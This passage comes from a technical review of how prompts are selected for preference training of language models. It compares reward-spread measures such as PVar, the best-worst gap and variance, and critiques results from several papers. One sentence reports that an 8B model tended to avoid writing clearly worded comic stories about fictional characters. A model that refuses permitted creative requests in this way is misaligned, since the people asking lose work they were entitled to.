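None of these leads is strong evidence on its own. Guo and colleagues report a standard error of 1 to 2 points for their scores, about what benchmarks of 500 or 805 prompts would produce. They report no repeat runs with different random seeds. Their figures therefore don't show how much scores would vary between two training runs on equally good data.

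The consistency is better evidence. They repeated the experiment with $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the top half again beat the random half on the length-controlled score in all four cases, by 0.9 to 2.8 points. Eight wins out of eight would happen by luck once in 256 tries if the runs were independent. They aren't fully independent, because they share prompts, base models and a reward model, but a small real advantage for the top half is still the likeliest explanation. (One row of the repeat looks like a copying error. Mistral's Arena-Hard scores on Chatbot Arena prompts are 20.4, 18.0 and 16.7 at both values of $\beta$.)

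The results for the bottom half fit the vanishing-gradient argument poorly, since it predicts that those prompts teach little. Llama's length-controlled win rate was 24.8 before training. Training on the top half of UltraFeedback raised it by 11.4 points, and training on the bottom half raised it by 10.0, nearly nine tenths as much. Over all eight cases, the bottom half trailed the random half by only 0.2 points on average and beat it in two. This is less surprising if DPO takes a full-sized step on a labelled pair even when the two scores nearly tie. Splitting at the median is also a crude test, because many prompts in both collections have fairly high PVar, and plenty of useful ones may fall just below the median.

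Guo and colleagues wanted to test whether prompts with higher PVar have larger gradients in practice, but they report training loss and margins, not gradient norms. On Chatbot Arena prompts, the loss fell fastest and ended lowest for the half with the highest PVar. That could happen even if the model learned nothing useful from those prompts, since a very good response is easier to tell from a very bad one than from one of similar quality.

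A more serious problem is that the same reward model ranks the prompts and labels the pairs, and its labels are least reliable on low-PVar prompts, where the responses have nearly equal scores. The top half could therefore produce a better model because its prompts are more useful for training, or only because its labels contain fewer mistakes. Ranking with one reward model and labelling each half with a better judge would separate the two explanations. The benchmarks do use a different judge, so the gain isn't just higher scores from the reward model that chose the data.

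The main experiment also did not include a run on all the prompts, so it doesn't show whether dropping half the pool improves the model. A developer who has ranked a pool by PVar already has scored responses for every prompt in it, so training on the whole pool would require only extra training steps.

### A tenth of UltraFeedback against all of it

In the one comparison with a full dataset, Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest PVar, using the dataset's own response pairs and GPT-4 labels. They used the Skywork reward model only to select prompts, so the run separates the reward model's two uses, prompt selection and preference labeling. It doesn't directly show how many human labels a developer could save.

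| Training data | Length-controlled win rate, % | AlpacaEval win rate, % | Arena-Hard win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Top tenth by PVar | 34.3 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| All prompts, best checkpoint | 32.5 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| All prompts, end of training | 32.5 | 36.4 | 28.8 |

The most striking result in the work is that training on a tenth of the data, selected by PVar, produced a better model than training on all of it. However, the experiment did not include a randomly chosen tenth for comparison. The full run reached its best checkpoint after about 64 percent of the data and did not improve afterwards. If UltraFeedback's pairs stop helping early, or if long training on other models' responses does some harm, a random tenth might also have scored around 34. Without that control, the 1.8-point lead on the length-controlled score can't be credited to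 PVar.

The source of the pairs seems to have mattered more than the choice of prompts. In the main experiment, Llama trained on its own responses to the *bottom* half of UltraFeedback scored 34.8 on length-controlled win rate and 30.7 on Arena-Hard. It did slightly worse when trained on the dataset's own pairs for the selected tenth of prompts, and clearly worse when trained on the dataset's own pairs for all prompts.

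Guo and colleagues also compare answers from models trained on high-PVar and low-PVar prompts. When asked why turkey became the official food of Thanksgiving, the high-PVar model corrected the premise, while the low-PVar model accepted it. Guo and colleagues suggest that high-PVar prompts often reflect human disagreement over complex criteria. A couple of chosen examples can't establish that, and neither can PVar, because a single reward model can give responses very different scores even when every human rater would rank them in the same order.

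### PVar against the best-worst gap

Selecting by the best-worst gap is more common, so Guo and colleagues tested PVar against it. They used prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and from WebGPT, factual questions with answers researched on the web. They trained Llama on the top half of the prompts by each measure and repeated the test with Skywork reward models of 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters.

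| Prompts | Size of reward model | PVar's lead in win rate, points | PVar's lead in length-controlled win rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8 billion | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 3 billion | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 1 billion | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| WebGPT | 8 billion | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| WebGPT | 3 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| WebGPT | 1 billion | 1.5 | 0.9 |

PVar won all six comparisons on both scores. The figures don't support Guo and colleagues' further claim that its lead widens significantly with the 1-billion model, which they take as proof that PVar handles noisy rewards better. On HH-RLHF, the lead in plain win rate falls from 2.0 points to 1.0. The length-controlled lead is larger with the smallest model than with the largest, but it peaks with the middle one. Between the 3-billion and the 1-billion model, PVar's lead shrinks on both prompt sets and both scores.

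The claim would have explained why PVar works. If extreme scores are often mistakes, PVar's resistance to them should help most when the reward model is weakest. But the size of the reward model made little difference. Selecting prompts with the 1-billion-parameter model gave the best length-controlled score on HH-RLHF, 36.4, compared with 35.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model. It isn't clear whether the small models also labelled the pairs or only ranked the prompts, which would change what can be concluded about noise from the test.

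Some of the other scores suggest that noise accounts for much of the difference. On HH-RLHF with the 8-billion model, the top half by gap had a length-controlled win rate of 34.7, below the 35.0 of the bottom half by PVar. With the 3-billion model, it was 33.7 against 34.9. A wide gap forces PVar up. With five responses and a gap of 4, for example, PVar can't be lower than about 0.09. The top halves by the two measures therefore probably share many prompts, and selecting by gap probably leaves out most of the bottom half by PVar. It would be strange if the prompts selected by gap were really worse than those. An error of a point or two in each score would explain these results and most of PVar's lead. There is no random half on these two prompt sets, so the test doesn't show whether selecting by gap helped at all.

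### Choosing which prompts to rewrite

Ye and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst sampled scores worked at least as well as any other measure they tried. Their method, eva, selects prompts with high regret, meaning that the model's reward falls well short of what the best possible policy would earn. That policy is unknown, so for DPO they use the gap as an estimate of regret. They argue that this selects prompts of medium difficulty, because the gap is small when a prompt is so hard that all its responses are poor or so easy that all of them are good.

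They started with the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and used ArmoRM as the reward model. A first round of DPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 41.3 to 51.6. The second round went as follows:

1. Sample six responses to each prompt, score them, and compute the measure of spread.
2. Draw a quarter of the prompts, with probability proportional to the measure.
3. Have a language model rewrite each of them through four steps, making it harder or moving it to a new topic.
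4. Combine rewritten and original prompts in a ratio of four to one, and train on fresh best-worst pairs.

They then varied the measure and kept the rest fixed.

| Measure used to draw prompts for rewriting | Arena-Hard win rate, % | Length-controlled win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| Best-worst gap | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| Best minus average | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Best minus second best | 60.0 | 56.0 |
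| High average reward | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| None (uniform draw) | 57.5 | 53.4 |
| Low average reward | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| Reward variance | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| Inverted gap | 52.3 | 53.8 |

The clearest contrast is that weighting prompts by the gap beat weighting them by its inverse by 7.8 points on Arena-Hard. Inverse weighting gives enormous weight to prompts whose responses nearly tie, so this result mostly shows that such prompts are poor starting points for new ones. Weighting by the gap beat uniform sampling by 2.6 points. That is weak evidence on its own, given 500 benchmark prompts and a single random seed, but the two related measures reached almost the same score as the gap.

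The length-controlled results changed much less. With the gap as the measure, the whole second round added only 0.3 points to the length-controlled score, compared with 8.5 points on Arena-Hard. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from longer answers, because the reported win rate isn't corrected for length and the model's average answer on that benchmark grew about an eighth longer in that round.

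Rewriting makes this an indirect test of selection. The measure describes the original prompts, but four fifths of the training prompts are rewrites, which may have a quite different spread. The experiment shows which prompts are good to rewrite, but some of those could still be poor to train on unchanged.

Ye and colleagues also ran the second round without rewriting. Taking the prompts with the largest gaps gave 56.1 on Arena-Hard, and drawing them with probability proportional to the gap gave 55.3. Both beat the starting score of 51.6, but no run used a random subset of the same prompts, so the extra training could account for the whole gain. The closest thing to a control, a second round on 10,000 new, unselected UltraFeedback prompts, reached 59.8, higher than either run on old prompts selected by gap. On the length-controlled score, both runs without rewriting fell slightly, from 55.0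 to 54.1 and 54.2.

Another of their experiments shows how much these scores depend on the number of prompts per round. With 10,000 prompts per round, the second round on new, unselected prompts raised Arena-Hard from 51.6 to 59.8. With 20,000, the same procedure lowered it from 53.2 to 47.0. They say they did not search extensively for good training settings. Because the results vary this much, a difference of 2 or 3 points between two ways of drawing prompts is hard to interpret.

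### Variance, gap or PVar

Guo and colleagues prefer PVar to the gap, and Ye and colleagues prefer the gap to reward variance. These preferences don't support ranking PVar first, the gap second and variance last, because PVar is nearly proportional to variance when score differences are small, and neither project compared the two directly. The projects also used the measures differently. Guo's team kept a fixed half of the prompts, while Ye's team drew prompts by weight and rewrote them.

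The poor showing of variance in eva is puzzling on mathematical grounds. For six responses,

$$\frac{\text{Gap}(x)^2}{12} \;\le\; \text{Var}(x) \;\le\; \frac{\text{Gap}(x)^2}{4}.$$

For a given gap between the best and worst of six rewards, variance is lowest when the other four are exactly halfway between them and highest when three are at each end. So if two prompts have equal variance, one's gap can be at most $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.7) times the other's. Ye and colleagues write that prompts with equal variance can differ greatly in range, and that variance is only weakly correlated with their own measure across prompts. If their measure in that comparison is the gap, the correlation could be weak only if most prompts had similar gaps.

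Another possible explanation is that variance squares differences in reward. Because eva draws prompts in proportion to the measure, a prompt with twice the gap is twice as likely to be drawn under the gap and roughly four times as likely under variance. Variance therefore concentrates the draw on fewer prompts, which may reduce variety. But Ye and colleagues still got 59.5 when they rewrote only the prompts with the largest gaps, which is also a concentrated choice. Variance should have scored close to that, and its 54.8, from a single run, may partly be bad luck. Weighting by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the gap, would have been a fairer comparison.

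The best measure may also depend on the training method. DPO with best-versus-worst pairing trains only on the highest- and lowest-reward responses, so the gap between their rewards describes that pair directly. Variance and PVar fit this method less well because both include the middle responses. Ye and colleagues similarly argue that at DPO's ideal solution, the policy's implicit reward separates the two responses by the full gap, so the loss can fall furthest on pairs with wide gaps. GRPO uses every sampled response, and the gradient theorems for reinforcement learning are about variance, so variance may suit GRPO better.

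At least one production system fits that division. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes developing a social chat model from Llama 3.1 70B. For reinforcement learning, the team picks user prompts whose responses get low scores or vary widely in reward. They found that ranking prompts by lowest average reward was unreliable because the averages often reflected conversation length and other matters of style. They also switched from online DPO to a variant of GRPO after a test on live users, and they credit the improvement to GRPO's use of every response's score.

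A developer could also select prompts by the size of the training update itself instead of the spread of reward. Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026), in *SPROUT*, did this for an image generator by training a small text model to predict the gradient norm each prompt would produce. Averaged over three seeds, their method reached the final score of uniform sampling in about 44 percent as many iterations, and it also beat a sampler based on reward variance. Part of its lead over that sampler may come from the predictor's ability to rank prompts before any images have been generated for them, which the variance-based sampler can't do.

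## The case that widely spread rewards mark a poor prompt

A wide spread of rewards may be a sign that a prompt doesn't make clear what the user wants. Guo and colleagues and Ye and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the policy still has something to learn from the prompt. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a filter partly on the idea that unclear prompts produce wide spreads, and they report large gains from dropping prompts whose responses differ widely in reward and whose worst response is poor. *AIR* also favours prompts with a narrow spread, but it measures the spread across several models and explains the benefit differently.

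### Why an unclear prompt might spread the scores

Yu and colleagues hypothesize that low-quality prompts lead to low-quality responses, because a model given unclear or contradictory instructions tends to answer badly. They also hypothesize that such prompts lead to more varied responses, because the model has to fill in what is missing. Some responses then match what the user meant and others don't, so their rewards vary widely.

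Yu and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains only a scene of dialogue between members of a school literature club, with no instruction. A model could continue the scene, summarize it or edit it. Under best-versus-worst pairing, the chosen response may then be the one where the model's guess about the task was luckiest, and the policy learns little about doing any of these tasks well. They also cite a 2024 paper on β-DPO, a variant of DPO, in which Wu and colleagues found that pairs with small gaps were more informative and trained better models.

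The argument gives a reason to expect widely spread rewards from unclear prompts, but filtering by spread works only if most prompts with widely spread rewards are unclear. A clear but difficult maths problem that the model solves one time in five also has a wide spread, and so does a request that the model sometimes refuses. An unclear prompt can have a narrow spread if the model makes the same guess every time. How well spread identifies unclear prompts therefore depends on the mix of prompts in the pool.

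### Three filters on WildChat

The method is called RIP, for Rejecting Instruction Preferences. It samples responses from the policy, forms a best-versus-worst pair $(y_w, y_l)$, and keeps the prompt only if the pair passes three tests:

- **Rejected reward:** $r(x,y_l) \ge \tau_1$.
- **Rejected length:** $\text{len}(y_l) \ge \tau_2$.
- **Best-worst gap:** $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) \le \tau_3$.

The minimum reward comes from the hypothesis about low-quality responses, and the limit on the gap comes from the hypothesis about varied ones. The minimum length comes from earlier findings that the length of training responses, including rejected ones, correlates strongly with the final model's performance.

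In their plain-language summary for ICML, the conference that published the work, Yu and colleagues describe a small gap as the warning sign. They also reverse the inequality in the appendix's limit for the main run. Both are probably mistakes, because the paper's argument and comparisons favour small gaps.

The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Yu and colleagues removed non-English prompts and about 70,000 near-identical requests related to the image generator Midjourney, which left about 190,000. They used 20,000 of these to train Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, because their validation score levelled off beyond that number. They sampled 64 responses per prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. In a separate run, Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct scored each response ten times on a scale of 0 to 10, and they averaged the scores. In the best run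 with ArmoRM, they set each of the three thresholds at the median, and 4,538 prompts, or 23 percent, passed all three.

With 64 responses, a single failure can determine both the rejected reward and the gap. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected gap is about 4.7 standard deviations, twice that for five responses. A prompt that the model handles well 63 times out of 64 can therefore fail the filter even though its reward variance is small. RIP's tests depend more on how badly the model sometimes fails than on how much its responses usually vary.

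### What the filtered models gained

Yu and colleagues evaluated their models on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and WildBench. WildBench consists of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, and a language model scores the responses using a checklist for each task.

| Model and training data | Prompts | Length-controlled win rate, % | Arena-Hard, % | WildBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before DPO | – | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
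| Llama 8B, unfiltered, ArmoRM | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 8B, RIP, ArmoRM | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama 8B, unfiltered, 405B judge | 16,837 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama 8B, RIP, 405B judge | 5,999 | 44.3 | 42.5 | 43.9 |
| Llama 70B, before DPO | – | 38.9 | 67.5 | 52.8 |
| Llama 70B, unfiltered, ArmoRM | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 70B, RIP, ArmoRM | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

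In their abstract, Yu and colleagues report that the 8B model gained 9.4 points on AlpacaEval, 8.7 on Arena-Hard and 9.9 on WildBench. In their results, the gains over training on unfiltered data are 9.4, 5.2 and 4.1 points, respectively. They also report in the abstract that RIP raised the 70B model's Arena-Hard score from 67.5 to 82.9, but 67.5 is the score before any DPO. Training on 40,000 unfiltered prompts raised it to 70.5, so filtering added 12.4 points.

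These gains are still much larger than in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where the top half beat a random half by an average of 1.9 points. Filtering also helped when the number of prompts was the same. When Yu and colleagues filtered a larger pool down to 20,000 prompts, the 8B model reached a length-controlled win rate of 58.5, compared with 48.4 for 20,000 unfiltered prompts. Longer answers don't explain the gains, since the filtered model's AlpacaEval answers averaged 2,048 characters, slightly fewer than the unfiltered model's 2,134.

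RIP's advantage over other filters depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, RIP scored 43.1. Keeping prompts whose chosen and rejected responses shared many words gave 42.6, and keeping those that the 405B model judged useful gave 42.0. Both are within the margin of error of RIP's score, about two points either way. On AlpacaEval, however, none of the six other filtering methods beat unfiltered data by more than 0.6 points on the length-controlled score.

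Some of what RIP detects seems to be a property of the prompts rather than of one policy. When Yu and colleagues used the 8B model's responses to choose prompts for the 70B model, the 70B model scored 76.7 on Arena-Hard, compared with 70.5 without filtering and 82.9 when they used its own responses.

Yu and colleagues also tested RIP on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each, which people rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Filtering raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.2 to 34.6, Arena-Hard from 26.8 to 35.0 and WildBench from 37.1 to 39.5. They present this as evidence that the method works with human scores, but the only filter in that run was a minimum length for the rejected response. The human ratings decided which response counted as rejected. No prompt was dropped for a low rating or a wide gap between the two ratings, so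 the result isn't evidence about the spread of rewards.

### How much the gap filter does

A low rejected reward could produce the whole effect that Yu and colleagues attribute partly to the gap, because a very bad worst response also widens the gap. Their appendix reports each filter's separate effect on WildChat, measured by the average ArmoRM score of the trained model's answers to 470 validation prompts.

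| Prompts kept | Validation score |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 0.1831 |
| Random 10,000 | 0.1820 |
| Half with the widest gaps | 0.1799 |
| Half with the narrowest gaps | 0.1854 |
| Quarter with the narrowest gaps | 0.1841 |
| Half with the longest rejected responses | 0.1857 |
| Half with the highest rejected rewards | 0.1857 |
| Top 40 percent by rejected reward | 0.1880 |
| Prompts that pass all three filters | 0.1898 |

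When half the prompts were kept, the gap filter did almost as well as either of the other two, delivering about a third of the full method's improvement over unfiltered data. The half with the widest gaps did worse than a random half, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found when they kept the half with the highest PVar. On HelpSteer2, where the gap was a difference between human ratings, the validation score fell from 0.1482 for the quarter of prompts with the narrowest gaps to 0.1441 for the quarter with the widest. These are single runs, and ArmoRM scored the validation answers on both datasets as well as the WildChat training responses. Still, the results point in the same direction, which is reasonable evidence that wide-gap prompts were worse to train on in these collections.

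To find out whether the gap matters apart from the rejected response, one has to add the gap filter to the other two. Yu and colleagues report that comparison too:

| Filters on WildChat, 8B model | Prompts | Length-controlled win rate, % | Plain win rate, % | Arena-Hard, % | WildBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Rejected reward and length | 6,762 | 57.1 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
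| Rejected reward, length and gap | 4,538 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

The two filters on the rejected response account for 8.7 points of the 9.4-point gain on the length-controlled AlpacaEval score, 4.4 of the 5.2 on Arena-Hard and 4.0 of the 4.1 on WildBench. Adding the gap filter substantially raised only the plain AlpacaEval win rate. Longer answers probably explain most of that rise, since the length-controlled score hardly changed.

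The other two filters remove many of the prompts with wide gaps before the gap filter applies. The gap limit was the median, so about half of all prompts would pass it, but 67 percent of the prompts that passed the other filters did. The wide-gap prompts that remain also fit the ambiguity argument poorly. In this run, the rejected response had to score at least 0.126 and the gap could be at most 0.042, so a prompt that met the minimum reward could fail on the gap only if its best response scored above 0.168. At that stage, the gap filter drops prompts with an acceptable worst response and a good best one, so bad responses to a confusing prompt can't be the reason for dropping them.

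The run with the 405B judge had a similar overlap. Requiring the rejected response to score at least 8 out of 10 already kept the gap to 2 or less, before the separate limit of 1 applied. The 8B model's highest length-controlled score, 60.2, came from a run that didn't apply the gap filter to its training prompts. Yu and colleagues had the model write new prompts in the style of the 4,538 that had passed RIP, then filtered the new prompts by rejected reward and length.

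### What the filters removed

To check whether RIP removes poor prompts, Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Llama 405B to rate WildChat prompts from 1 to 5 for usefulness in training. They counted a prompt as low-quality if both models gave it one of the two worst ratings, and as unsafe if either model refused it at least once in three attempts.

| Filter | Low-quality prompts among those kept, % | Unsafe prompts among those kept, % |
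|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 12.27 |
| Rejected reward | 10.4 | 0.04 |
| Rejected length | 13.9 | 0.02 |
| Gap | 17.7 | 8.07 |
| All three | 8.9 | 0.00 |

The gap was the weakest of the three signs of a poor prompt. When the gap filter kept half the prompts, about 28 percent of those it removed were low-quality, compared with 18 percent of those it kept. Prompts with wide gaps were more likely to be poor, but most of them were not poor by this standard.

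The same arithmetic applies to RIP as a whole, which removed 77 percent of the prompts. About 27 percent of the removed prompts were low-quality and 16 percent were unsafe, so at least 57 percent were neither. That figure is probably too high, because Yu and colleagues read the prompts and found that the two models sometimes gave poor ones a middling rating. Even so, RIP seems to improve training partly by removing prompts that had no obvious flaws.

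Some of the groups of removed prompts that Yu and colleagues describe fit the ambiguity argument well. One contained 804 film-style scripts with no instruction, and more than three quarters of them had gaps above the median. Another contained 279 prompts, most of them bare excerpts from stories.

Other groups were clear enough. In 646 prompts, the user pasted in a chat message and asked for a very short reply. About 90 percent of the rejected responses in that group were among the shortest quarter, as expected given the request. Another 466 prompts mostly asked for comic stories about fictional characters. These requests were clearly worded, but the 8B model tended to avoid writing such stories.

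The gap filter removed some bare code snippets and vague requests to improve code, which a model could interpret in several ways. It also removed short software questions for which both the best and the worst responses scored highly. Yu and colleagues accept that prompts with wide gaps "are not necessarily low-quality". They suggest that a prompt is less useful for training when its request is unspecific and the responses to it are very different.

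A model trained without any unsafe prompts may get little practice at telling which requests to refuse, and the three benchmarks aren't designed to test that skill. Refusals tend to be short and to score badly, so filtering by minimum reward and length removes almost every prompt that sometimes gets one. The hacking request that Guo and colleagues give as an example of a high-PVar prompt is one such prompt. Yu and colleagues suggest that filtering might make models safer, but they leave safety evaluation to later work.

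### Low variance across different models

*AIR* argues for choosing prompts with a narrow spread of scores. When several models answer a prompt almost equally well, the policy has to learn subtle preferences to tell the answers apart. It can learn from obvious errors when the scores vary widely, but the paper argues that these teach it less.

The experiments started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of multi-turn conversations with chatbots, and the responses came from a pool of 17 open models that included Tülu 3 8B SFT. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct gave each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9 without seeing the others. Each test of a single change used 30,000 preference pairs and one epoch of DPO.

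*AIR* collected five responses to each prompt from different models and divided the prompts into three groups by the variance of the responses' scores: up to 1.5, from 1.5 to 3, and above 3. Training on the low-variance group gave the best results, beating higher-variance prompts by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard.

In a second comparison, *AIR* tested low-variance prompts against prompts chosen by quality ratings in the style of InsTag, an earlier method for tagging prompts. Llama 70B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated each prompt for clarity, specificity and coherence, and *AIR* trained a model on the prompts that got the top rating. The model trained on low-variance prompts scored 2.2 points higher on average across the benchmarks.

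That result counts against the ambiguity explanation. If low variance helped mainly by screening out unclear prompts, choosing the clearest prompts directly should have worked about as well. Yu and colleagues also found that keeping only the prompts the 405B model rated useful lowered the length-controlled win rate from 48.4 to 45.5. But language models may be poor at spotting an ambiguity until they see the responses it produces. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that responses are better evidence of a prompt's quality than the prompt alone. Neither project had people check which prompts were ambiguous, so the question remains open.

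The variance groups in *AIR* also differed in other ways that could explain the result. With five whole-number scores, a variance of 1.5 or less means the best and worst scores are at most 3 apart, and a variance above 3 means they are at least 4 apart. In separate tests, *AIR* found that pairs with a gap of 4 or more train worse models than pairs with a gap of 2 or 3. The benefit of low-variance prompts could therefore come from better pairs. Every prompt in the high-variance group must also have had at least one response that scored 5 or lower, so a wide spread and a bad worst response occur together, as in RIP. *AIR* held the distribution of gaps fixed when it tested the effect of absolute scores, but it describes no such control for the variance groups.

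The choice of models adds another difficulty, because one answer from a weak model can move a clear prompt out of the low-variance group. Average scores in the pool ranged from 3.6 for Phi-3-mini to 7.1 for Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct, and four responses that score 7 and one that scores 3 have a variance of 2.56. The experiment also measured variance across the pool, while the vanishing-gradient argument concerns variance across the policy's own responses. A prompt could have a high variance across the pool even if the policy gives equally good answers every time.

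When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the responses, low-variance prompts again did best on every benchmark except Eurus, a group of coding, maths, reasoning and instruction-following tests. *AIR* states that its findings also hold for prompts from UltraFeedback, but the only results it reports for those prompts compare ways to score responses and do not test the effect of variance.

The best evidence in *AIR* for an effect of variance itself is a gain smaller than the headline differences. Low-variance selection still added 1.07 points to the average across five benchmarks when it came last in a series of changes, after restrictions on the gap and the absolute scores. This suggests that poor pairs don't explain the whole benefit, although each step was run only once, with 14,000 preference pairs instead of 30,000, and the earlier restrictions may have left some differences in the pairs.

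## The case for prompts on which reward models disagree

The experiments described so far measured how well different prompts train the policy. A preference label can also train the reward model, and the best prompts for that purpose may be different. If a reward model already predicts a rater's choice almost perfectly, paying for the label adds little. On this view, a developer should buy labels where the reward model is unsure. A wide spread of scores from a single reward model often means that the model is confident, so it doesn't show that the model is unsure.

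### What a label adds to the reward model

Suppose a reward model scores two responses 3 points apart. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a probability of 0.95 that a rater prefers the higher-scored one. If the model is right, the rater's answer is nearly a foregone conclusion. Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity, makes this exact. For the true gap $g$ between two scores, one label carries

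$$I(g) = p(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(g).$$

The quantity $p(1-p)$ is about 0.045 for a gap of 3 and about 0.25 for a gap of 0.2, more than five times as much. If $n$ raters label the same pair independently, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. With a hundred labels, the standard error is about 0.20 for a gap of 0.2 and about 0.47 for a gap of 3.

Preference variance (PVar) ranks prompts in exactly the opposite order. Because $p(1-p) = \tfrac14 - (p-\tfrac12)^2$, averaging over all pairs of a prompt's responses gives

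$$\text{average label information} = \tfrac14 - \text{PVar}(x).$$

The prompts that Guo and colleagues keep are therefore the ones whose labels would, on average, add least to an already accurate reward model. Of the two prompts compared earlier, the one with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has an average of 0.121, and the one with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 has an average of 0.157. Pairing the best response with the worst makes the label even less informative, because the gap of 4 in either prompt gives only 0.018.

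This doesn't contradict their results, because they use the labels to train a policy with DPO, and that policy starts with no implicit preference on any pair. A prompt can therefore be good for training the policy even if it is poor for training the reward model.

The formula for a single gap leaves out how much the two responses differ in content. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and let $z$ be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. A label then gives information about the weights equal to the matrix $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, which is zero when the responses are identical. Labelling two versions of "yes, I am an AI assistant" therefore adds almost nothing, even though $p$ is one half, while a tie between two very different responses can be worth labelling.

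### Raters make fewer mistakes on wide gaps

Raters are also most often wrong on near ties. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that a rater is more likely to pick the better response when the difference in quality is larger. In their example, the probability of a correct choice is $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference and $\beta$ here is the rater's ability. If the true scores of a prompt's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, raters label 67.5 percent of random pairs correctly when $\beta\sigma_x = 1$ and 77.8 percent when $\beta\sigma_x = 2$. Doubling the spread in quality therefore improves the labels as much as doubling the raters' ability.

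That supports choosing prompts with a wide spread, at least if the reward model's scores track true quality. But another result in the same paper favours near ties. The bound on the error in a learned score gap has $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, so it becomes very loose for pairs where $p$ is near 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should use responses "relatively close in reward".

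Which consideration matters more depends on how the developer uses the labels. DPO with one label per pair treats each label as correct, so a wrong label trains the policy toward the worse response. On a gap of 0.2, a single label is wrong 45 percent of the time, and establishing which response is better, at two standard errors, would take about 400 labels on that pair. A reward model fitted to many labels can average out the mistakes, and the proportion of raters who choose each response is evidence of the size of the gap.

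Poor raters weaken the case for labeling near ties, even when the goal is to fit a reward model. If a rater has ability $\beta$, the information their label gives about the true gap $\Delta r$ is $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, where $p = \sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$. At $\beta = 1$, a label on a gap of 0.2 is about 5.5 times as informative as a label on a gap of 3. At $\beta = 0.5$, both labels are less informative, with values of 0.062 and 0.037, and the ratio falls to about 1.7.

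Sun and colleagues suggest widening the gaps another way, by having raters compare responses to different prompts. They prove that this raises the expected share of correct labels for a broad class of score distributions. This method wouldn't require selecting prompts by spread.

### Lack of knowledge and plain ambiguity

When a reward model predicts 0.5, raters may really be evenly split, or the model may simply not have learned what they prefer. One model's prediction can't separate these cases, but the predictions of several models sometimes can. Suppose four models all predict 0.5 for one pair, and predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 for another. The average $\bar p$ is 0.5 both times. For $J$ models with predictions $p_j$, the total uncertainty about the label splits into two parts:

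$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac1J\sum_{j} p_j(1-p_j) + \frac1J\sum_{j}(p_j-\bar p)^2.$$

The first sum is the ambiguity that remains even if one of the models is right, and the second is the disagreement among them. For the pair on which all four models predict 0.5, the first contributes 0.25 and the second contributes 0. For the other pair, they contribute 0.09 and 0.16.

A label on the first pair can't favour one model over another, since they all made the same prediction. A single label on the second pair makes two of the models nine times as credible relative to the other two. Researchers who want to buy labels therefore look for disagreement and not just predictions near one half.

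The size of the gap still matters. If the models' predicted gaps have a small standard deviation $s$ around their average, a label provides roughly $\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,s^2$ of expected information about which model is right.

| Average predicted gap | Standard deviation between models | Approximate value of a label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.031 |

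A pair with a wide average gap can be more useful to label than a near tie if the reward models disagree about the first and agree about the second. The best pairs to label have a small average gap and a lot of disagreement. This assumes that the models disagree because the existing data leave the answer uncertain. If they disagree for other reasons, or agree where the data are thin, the second sum doesn't measure that uncertainty.

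### Several heads or several models

The way to get several reward scores with the least compute is to put several output layers, or heads, on one model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained a reward model from Gemma-2B-it on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then added nine more heads, froze the rest of the network and trained the ten heads, which together have only 20,480 parameters. On responses from four public test sets, the median variance of the ten scores was above 3.

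Such a variance could come from heads that rank responses identically but add different constants. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also computed the variance of the score difference between the preferred and the rejected response. This variance was also substantial, so the heads differ by more than added constants.

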